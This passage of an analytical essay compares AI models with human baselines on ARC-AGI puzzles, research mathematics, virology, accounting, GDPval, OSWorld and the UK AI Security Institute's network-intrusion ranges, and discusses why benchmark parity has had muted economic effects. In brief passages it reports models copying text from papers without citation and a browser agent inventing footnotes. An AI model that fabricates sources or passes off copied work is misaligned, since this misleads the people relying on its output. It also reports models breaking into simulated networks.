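Effort explains much of the rest. In StarCraft, programs had been improving in competitions for years but were still far from professional level when DeepMind announced its project in November 2016. A writer at Game Developer expected several more years of work, but DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Komincz 25 months after the announcement. In Go, DeepMind's programs went from the first win over a professional to the best player in the world in under two years. In both games, a well-funded laboratory with a new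 method crossed the professional range in about two years, after decades of slower work by others.

The choice of human level can change an interval as much as either of these. At the average pace of the 49-year climb in chess, machines would take about 16 years to get from an average player's rating of 1,500 to a professional's 2,200. On ImageNet, AI Impacts treats the annotator with 5.1% errors as a trained human, while *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same score as average and requires half as many errors for "superhuman". Under that definition, the climb from beginner to superhuman took four years, from 2013 to 2017, instead of three.

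## How fast have models passed people on puzzles, mathematics and science tests?

On the reading tests, models could learn from tens of thousands of examples. In November 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to remove that advantage. Each of its puzzles follows a different rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little with new ones.

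### ARC-AGI-1: five years behind, then a jump

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the correct result for a new grid. This requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no language or factual knowledge.

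*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original human baseline came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the 100 private puzzles. In a later study, 1,729 crowd workers tried the public puzzles. According to the essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, they averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, but the baseline rises to 99% if a puzzle counts as solved when at least one of its ten assigned workers solved it.

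Models stayed far below both figures for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, and the record was still about 34% in early 2024. Language models on their own did worse, taking four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The higher score cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

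Both scores are higher than the crowd workers' and lower than those of the two original testers. The crowd workers had easier puzzles, if anything, so o3's lead is probably real. But OpenAI never released that preview, and the o3 it did release scored 53% at its medium setting, so the crossing date would be later in a record that counts only released models.

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5%, slightly above both testers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine later models with the same score and none higher. The remaining 1.5% is probably due to a flaw in the test, such as an ambiguous puzzle.

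### ARC-AGI-2: "everyone's puzzle" and the average person

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A puzzle may combine several interacting rules or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. This time the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, recruited a proper human panel. The 407 members of the public worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle qualified only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts.

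This panel has produced at least five human scores:

| Human score | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate averaged puzzle by puzzle |
| 66% | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| 60% | Average that ARC Prize has published for people |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average on the 120 puzzles used to score models |

The panel scored 100% because the foundation dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. If ten people try ten puzzles and exactly two people solve each one, the panel scores 100% but the average person scores 20%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives both the 60% average and the two-person rule, but the public leaderboard showed the panel's 100%, which readers could easily mistake for typical human performance.

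The 53% estimate comes from the essay on the human baseline. Nine or ten people tried each of the 120 puzzles, and about 4.8 on average solved it. The essay suggests that the 75% figure is higher because it includes many easier training puzzles. It also notes that some very hard puzzles got in by luck. A puzzle that only one person in nine can solve still has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two people in a group of nine. The pay probably lowered the average too, because people earning $5 per solution could make more by skipping hard puzzles.

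The 53% baseline is the most relevant for judging when models passed ordinary people, because it covers the puzzles that models attempt and, unlike the 100% baseline, doesn't combine the work of nine or ten people.

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues treat as indistinguishable from noise. By early December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% later that month, a statistical tie with the average person, since the standard error with 120 puzzles is 4.6 points. Google's Gemini Deep Think soon scored 85%, well above every average in the table.

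The essay's author then predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, solving 115 of the 120 puzzles. Models took 18 months to reach that score from 3%. The average person solves about 53% of the puzzles.

Some of this gain may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. While working on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number-to-colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that it was trained on ARC data, though not that it had seen the private puzzles. People on the panel had only a short tutorial. The scores show that models now solve these puzzles better than people do, but they are weaker evidence of how well models learn something unfamiliar.

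Systems that run on modest hardware have also improved quickly. The foundation's annual competition requires entries to run offline on such hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards.

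### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has a few controls, but gets no rules or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

About ten members of the public tried each game once, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. In most sessions, players again had 90 minutes and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize has published results for the 25 public games, which people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, and only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

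The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a model needs *a* actions to finish a level and the human baseline is *h*, its score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a cap of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the sixth counts six times as much as the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a player who stops after four of six levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%.

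The baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. (ARC Prize originally used the second-best player.) In momom2's *Shortform*, a critic compares the claim that people score 100% and AI under 1% to "p-hacking", meaning choosing a statistic that guarantees the desired result. The criticism is fair about people, because an average person would not score 100%, but it is too harsh about the models, which could do very little at launch. The foundation stops a run at five times the median human action count, so any finished level earns about 4% or more, and the best launch score of 0.5% means that Claude Opus 4.6 finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight.

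A rough estimate from the public results puts that average at no more than about 64%, applying the limit for unfinished games to the levels each player completed. The true figure is lower, because half of those who finish a level take more actions than the median. The private games used to score models are also harder than the public ones.

| Release | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
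| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for November come from two 2026 posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 on its results page without naming the setup, presumably the adapted one.

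The two setups differ mainly in memory. The standard setup preserves only the notes a model writes in its visible reply from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features the developer offers to its other customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even at its lowest reasoning setting, so poor memory seems to have held it back more than poor reasoning in the standard setup.

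The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, criticised OpenAI for advertising the 99.9% score. The criticism is right about the speed of progress, because the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% in eight weeks came from both a better model and a better setup. With the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues, though, that a generic setup understates what models can do in normal use.

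The adapted setup is the fairer of the two for comparing models with people, because a person remembers why they made their last move without writing it down. It also isn't tailored to these games, unlike some earlier attempts. One hand-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

GPT-6 Astra passed people in September 2026 by the foundation's measure. It used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. No model has matched that baseline on the standard setup, but the scores of 70% and 79% almost certainly beat the average person. People are still cheaper, because even though they succeed only 42% of the time, a finished game costs about $35 in fees and bonuses, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game.

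### Research mathematics: a contest that people couldn't lose

Models have also passed the measured human baselines in mathematics, including the one set by human teams on FrontierMath. The remaining tests use research problems, on which human performance is much harder to measure.

In the First Proof trial of June 2026, ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answer. Four AI systems attempted the problems, and anonymous specialists refereed the proofs. The best system, from ETH Zurich, used a panel of three leading chatbots to check and improve answers. It solved six problems according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), which summarises *Nature*'s report, and six or seven according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, came third.

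The ETH team found that on the problems no system solved, the models either missed a crucial idea that the human solution used or took the right approach but didn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, thought these problems were further from the published literature but not necessarily harder. The systems also copied methods, and sometimes whole sentences, from papers without citing them.

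*AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) describes the trial as a human victory, but people scored 10 out of 10 because every problem came from somebody who had already solved it. These contributors had chosen their own problems and taken as long as they needed. Nobody measured how many of the ten another mathematician could have solved in a day, and it might well be fewer than six.

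In the third batch, in October, each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems, and about thirty referees graded the results double-blind. First Proof (2026) reports nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, and seven for GPT-6 Astra alone. Both had solved two fewer in June, but with only ten problems in each batch, a rise of two could be chance. The cost of attempting all ten problems changed more clearly, falling from $117 for OpenAI's model in June to $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems, matching the pooled score of the ten mathematicians. Referees still found the writing weak, and judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

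Models can solve many more questions when they are given repeated attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers from 49 mathematicians. After five models had each made one attempt, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty runs by each of three of those models left 16 unsolved, and three runs by each of two models that reason for longer left two.

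In October and November, AI systems moved on to problems that nobody had solved. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The day before OpenAI's release, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. In November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported. The Riemann hypothesis,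 which had been open since 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

People start at zero on any list of open problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, and had 100% in First Proof, because the organisers selected problems by whether people had solved them. Suppose people and AI can each solve half of all problems, independently of one another. AI would score 50% on both kinds of list, while people would score 100% on the solved problems and 0% on the unsolved ones, even though the two are equally good.

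A fair baseline would need problems chosen before either people or models had tried them. Failing that, researchers could take a list of open problems and record who solves each one first over the following year. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute, because many obscure problems have had little attention. But generations of leading mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so their failure to solve it is a far more demanding baseline than any test panel, though only for that one problem.

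### Laboratory science

The best-known expert comparison in biology is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Models were already ahead of the experts when the test came out in April 2025.

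The baseline is demanding because virologists answered only questions in their own fields. This also means that people and models may have faced different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this caveat about a similar test on human pathogens, where the human baseline comes from subsets of questions matched to each expert.

Later scores on the virology test can be hard to compare with the virologists' average of 22.1%. Beam's results, for example, cover only the questions without images, where it is among the best models, but the experts' average covers the full test. Beam seems to be the same model that scored only 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where the leading models exceed 90%, so a high virology score is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles. The virology test also measures knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so outscoring virologists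 on it doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a whole experiment.

### Time to parity and time to ceiling

The table uses 95% as the ceiling. "At most" marks cases where an earlier model may have reached the score first.

| Test and publication date | Human baseline | First model to match it | Time to parity | Time to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 | Best of six students, 90% | o1, September 2024 | About 3.5 years | Unknown |
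| GPQA Diamond, November 2023 | PhD experts, 69.7% | o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 months | At most 24 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | Crowd workers, 64% | o3 preview, December 2024 | 61 months | At most 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two testers, 98% | Claude Fable 5 or earlier, by June 2026 | At most 79 months | None |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Average person, about 53% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 9 months | 9 months |
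| ARC-AGI-2 | Pooled panel, 100% | No model by November 2026 | Over 20 months | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025 | Virologists, 22.1% | o3 or earlier | None | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026, adapted setup | Median finisher | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 6 months | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Median finisher | No model by November 2026 | Over 8 months | – |

The shortest time to parity fell from 61 months on the first ARC test to nine on the second and about six on the third. Much of the 61 months passed before there were models that reason at length before answering, which *ARC-AGI-3* credits with the breakthrough. OpenAI introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024. Language models were at 5% when GPT-4o was released, and the o3 preview reached 75.7% only seven months later. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out after reasoning models existed, so their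 times to parity are better compared with those seven months than with the 61. On that comparison, models have been passing people on new ARC tests at a fairly steady pace since 2024, even though each test was harder than the last.

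## How fast have models passed professionals on job tasks, and what does that show?

AI models could pass accounting exams before they could do much accounting work. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across the exams for four professional qualifications, according to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o, released a year later, scored close to zero on realistic accounting tasks. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but an accountant has to find the right figures among a company's files, notice where they conflict and produce a finished table.

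### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, measured people and models on this kind of work in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). It hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. The four tasks were simplified versions of tasks in Mercor's APEX-Accounting benchmark, and each simulated a month-end close, when a company finalises its accounts for the month.

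The accountants averaged about 37% without AI. Scores on individual attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took 30 minutes to three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton also tested older models, so the results show roughly when AI passed the accountants.

| Model | Released | Score | Months after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
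| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Near 0% | −11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Above 37% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 69% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 100% | 15 |

Models took about 11 months to go from scoring almost nothing to matching the average accountant, and at most 15 more to reach a perfect score. The best human attempt scored about 90%, and models passed it somewhere between 4 and 15 months after passing the average. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the average accountant.

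The benchmark came out in July 2026, 15 months after the release of the first model to pass the accountants, so time to parity is negative. Mercor published the human scores in October, so anyone waiting for a human baseline would have learned a year and a half late that a model had passed the accountants. One advantage of the delay is that o3 and GPT-5 are unlikely to have trained on these tasks.

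The spring 2025 date is approximate because an average from 12 people could easily be off by 14 points, by the earlier calculation for a group this size. GPT-5's 69% is well outside that margin, so models had clearly passed the human average on these tasks by August 2025. But four tasks are a very small sample of month-end work. If tasks differ in difficulty by a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the human average for month-end work in general rises from 7 to 17 points, and the interval around it widens to roughly 4% to 70%. The perfect score is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that failed 14% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

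### Why the accountants scored so low

Mercor's task writers originally designed the tasks to make models fail. They added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin most of an answer. This can exaggerate a difference in ability. In a hypothetical task that requires noticing six such details, a 14-point difference in how often a person and a model notice each detail becomes a 56-point difference in the score. A person who notices each one 85% of the time would succeed in 38% of attempts, while a model that notices each one 99% of the time would succeed in 94%.

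The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, and their 37% was slightly better than expected for juniors. But some employers would consider a licensed accountant with more than five years' experience mid-level, and by that standard the group did much worse than expected.

The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company, which made the tasks harder than the same work in an office. The study didn't test client communication or deciding which questions to ask. It is good evidence that models are better than accountants at searching files and following detailed instructions, but weak evidence about the rest of the job.

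Barton expects this problem to grow as models improve. Some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. If developers keep making tasks harder to challenge models, a person working alone will keep scoring lower, and the models' lead over that person will grow even if the models don't improve.

Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each grading criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the US median wage, a ratio of 49. Part of that ratio reflects accuracy, because the accountants missed most of the criteria. Per attempt, the accountants cost about 18 times as much as the model (49 × 0.37). Neither ratio includes the time someone would spend checking the model's work.

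Mercor sells expert knowledge to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in results like these. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and its post on the accountants invites partners to get in touch. A dramatic result is good publicity, but Mercor also benefits when models fail tests, because developers then need more expert-made training data. Its interest therefore doesn't clearly favour either kind of result.

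The full APEX-Accounting benchmark has 160 private tasks set in ten fictional companies, and each task requires about seven files. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight of its attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now reports a top score of 71.5%, but for 100 tasks instead of 160. The accountants' 37% isn't a baseline for any of these scores, because the accountants did easier versions of the tasks.

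### GDPval: blind comparisons in 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval covers far more kinds of work. In *GDPVAL*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose nine large sectors of the US economy and up to five well-paid, mainly digital occupations in each, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, they reported needing an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, per task.

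For each public task, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons that its work won or tied. Each model produced three answers per task and three experts graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

| Model | Released | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
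| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

When GDPval appeared in September 2025, the best model scored just below 50%. Less than three months later, GPT-5.2 scored far above that level. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result. By April 2026, models from three developers had passed professionals on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

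Models reach parity sooner when ties count in their favour. If a model wins 42% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 48%, it scores 52%, even though experts prefer the professional's work more often. Ties can't easily explain GPT-5.2's result, because it lost only 29.1% of comparisons. Experts could have preferred the professionals' work more often only if at least 42% of comparisons had been ties.

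Two expert graders made the same choice 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they thought its work was better in about 23% of them. Random disagreement pulls every score towards 50%, as if some graders had tossed a coin. It therefore has little effect on when models reach parity, but it makes later leads look smaller than they are.

Bias is harder to rule out than noise, because graders could sometimes recognize a model's work by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Claude often wrote in the first person. Patwardhan and colleagues did not edit out these traits. A grader who distrusted AI could have marked the models' work down, while one impressed by polished formatting could have marked it up.

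Some of the rise also came from fixing simple faults. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its files, along with changes to its test setup, removed the squares and raised its win rate by about five points. OpenAI published the 220 tasks and their reference files in September 2025, so developers of later models could have practised on them or on similar tasks. Practice could account for some of the 23-point jump between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

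### What automatic grading can replace

Blind grading by experts took more than an hour per comparison on average, so OpenAI trained an AI grader for the public tasks. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues prefer human graders, partly because models often favour their own answers.

AI graders are more accurate when the criteria are specific. Benchek and colleagues had three experts check 1,687 yes-or-no criteria from their accounting tasks, such as whether a figure was correct. Their AI grader agreed with the majority of the experts on 97.1% of them. It passed 28 criteria it should have failed and failed 21 it should have passed, so its mistakes nearly cancel out in an average score. Choosing the better of two slide decks, by contrast, is a matter of taste, and an automatic grader may learn the tastes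 of the company that trained it.

Later uses of GDPval are less informative about how models compare with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models by comparing their work on the public tasks with each other's. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a rating of 1866, and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1730. The formula used for chess ratings implies that graders would prefer the newer model's work about 69% of the time. That is close to GPT-5.2's score against professionals, although the two Claude models were released only two months apart. The scale is anchored to a DeepSeek model instead of to people, so the ratings show continued progress but not how far models lead professionals.

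### Office software and medical advice

GPT-5.4 passed the students' 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified in March 2026, about 23 months after the original test came out. But a footnote in OpenAI's launch post could put the date a month earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February, originally scored 64.7%. It scored 74.0% when OpenAI later tested it with a setting that keeps screenshots at full resolution.

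The students could see the screen properly, so the higher score is the fairer one to compare with theirs. Sharper images alone added 9.3 points, which may account for about a third of the three-month gain from GPT-5.2's 47.3% to GPT-5.4's 75.0%.

In June, the best score on OSWorld 2.0, the longer and messier successor to OSWorld, was 20.6%. OpenAI has since reported 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Differences in setup or scoring probably contributed to such a steep rise in about three months.

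HealthBench, another OpenAI test, grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. In 2025 OpenAI used it to test whether physicians could improve on models' answers. Physicians improved on answers from September 2024 models but did not raise the scores of answers from April 2025 models. Physicians working without AI scored lower than those who had model answers to work from.

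Professionals could still add something to the earlier models' responses, but with the models released seven months later, the test could no longer detect any addition. This interval is different from time to parity. The format probably favoured the models, because physicians rarely write long replies to patients, and a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria. Physicians can also examine patients, order tests and follow up, none of which HealthBench measures.

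### Scales without a ceiling

Some evaluators use open-ended tasks to avoid the ceiling of a percentage score. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include tasks in which a model makes code run faster. Anthropic relates the speed-up to the hours a human expert would need to achieve it.

Speed-up has no fixed maximum, but experts have often been timed only up to a certain point. Suppose experts need four hours to make a program four times faster and eight hours to make it eight times faster. A model that makes it eight times faster has done eight hours of expert work. If a later model makes it 50 times faster, extending the pattern gives 50 hours, but experts might get there sooner with one clever idea or might never get there. The result shows that the later model is better, but converting it into expert hours is guesswork because no expert has been timed at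 that speed-up.

The UK AI Security Institute instead tests whether models can break into a series of increasingly difficult simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had never beaten that network.

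That took less than eight months, but it isn't a tier gap, because the networks represent levels of difficulty, not measured groups of people. The institute's estimates of how long experts would need allow a rough comparison with people, but they have the same weakness as METR's estimates for its longest tasks. The test also had no defenders, while a real security team might have noticed and stopped the models. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Once models beat the hardest network every time, this series also won't be able to measure further progress until the institute builds a harder one.

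### Parity without much economic effect

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued in February that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of automation, because models had matched professionals on its tasks from 44 occupations while the economic effects remained muted. Benchmarks need tasks that are clearly defined and easy to grade, and much real work is neither.

To show the difference, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand three real tasks to AI:

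- Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its figures were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after about forty comments, had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

This was the experience of one person, who spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. Models have improved greatly since, and the failure with the publishing site may already be out of date, since they passed the OSWorld baseline a month later. The researcher gave AI only a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task satisfactorily by the end of 2026.

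The article also argues that, however good the models are, people spend more time on the other parts of a job when AI takes over one part. For example, if a model writes better podcast questions than the staff, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A list of tasks that AI can do therefore makes a job look closer to automation than it is.

Patwardhan and colleagues had already offered another explanation for muted effects. Electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. On this view, GDPval measures what models can do before businesses have worked out how to use them, and we should expect weak productivity figures soon after models reach parity with professionals.

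### Why parity is the wrong threshold

Both explanations leave out the time needed to check a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it and redoes it if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the chance that the model's work is acceptable. On GDPval, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. It was therefore 90 times faster than an expert, but at its win rate of 39% it made the whole process only 1.12 times faster.

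The figures below use the same formula to roughly estimate what later models could save, assuming that review and model times stay the same and that experts accept every output that wins or ties.

| Win rate | Total time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1× |
| 50% (parity) | 316 minutes | 1.3× |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 231 minutes | 1.7× |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 175 minutes | 2.3× |
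| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6× |

Models start to save time at a win rate of about 28%, which o4-mini had already passed in April 2025. The time saved doesn't jump when models reach parity at 50%. If someone spends 109 minutes checking each result, even a perfect model makes the work only 3.6 times faster. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and review gets quicker with practice.

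It is optimistic because it doesn't count serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, so it gave a catastrophic answer on roughly one task in 55. In some occupations, one such error could cost more than the model saved on the other 54, so an employer would have good reason to keep paying for careful review.

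Savings shrink further when the tasks are only part of a job. If the tasks that suit AI took up 40% of an accountant's week, doing them instantly would let the accountant handle about 1.7 times as much work (1/0.6). If review still took 27% of the tasks' original time, as it does on GDPval (109/404), the figure would fall to 1.4. That would be a large gain for a profession, but far below the factor of 18 or 49 in Mercor's comparison.

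Evidence from working accountants also suggests moderate gains. In research described by MIT Sloan, accountants who used AI software to classify transactions and detect anomalies finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner. They also shifted about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as communication and quality assurance. Firms that choose to use AI may have been better organised to begin with, so the software may not have caused all of these gains.

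### Slow adoption or missing skills?

Data on how businesses use AI can help separate the two explanations. If adoption is the main obstacle, companies with access to the same models should differ widely in how much they use them. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Output volume is a crude measure of value, but model capability can't explain a gap between firms with the same models.

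Use is also growing quickly. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. These figures come from *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), a study by OpenAI's economists, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

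The economists also tested whether GDPval predicts where use will grow. Across 19 kinds of department, they compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on relevant GDPval tasks with how much faster the department's use of the most capable models grew. The correlation was 0.34, which means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. That range includes zero, so there may be no relationship. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may be useful for forecasting use, but it has too little data to show that they are.

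Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks leave out part of the work. GDPval's instructions usually include everything a model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted a similar weakness in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on understanding what a client really wants.

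Surge AI, which like Mercor sells data to AI developers, built *DAYJOB* (2026) to test for this weakness. The test has 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked, but a test that graded only the answer to her question would have given the agent full marks.

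In practice, people still supply much of this judgment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. Most benchmarks measure decisions about how to do a task, since the task itself is already set.

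Both explanations have support. The differences between firms show that adoption lags behind what models can already do, while the shorter instructions and the tax case show that a GDPval score overstates how well a model would do the whole job. The evidence doesn't yet show which matters more. If adoption were the only obstacle, models should do about as well on unfamiliar professional tests as on GDPval, but they do worse. People also still outperform models on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects.

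*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers professional fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12% on it in November. Whether that is far below human level depends on what a professional would score on the same tasks. Mercor's accountants got 37% on simplified tasks from their own profession.

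## How long do models take to climb from average to expert to top human performance?

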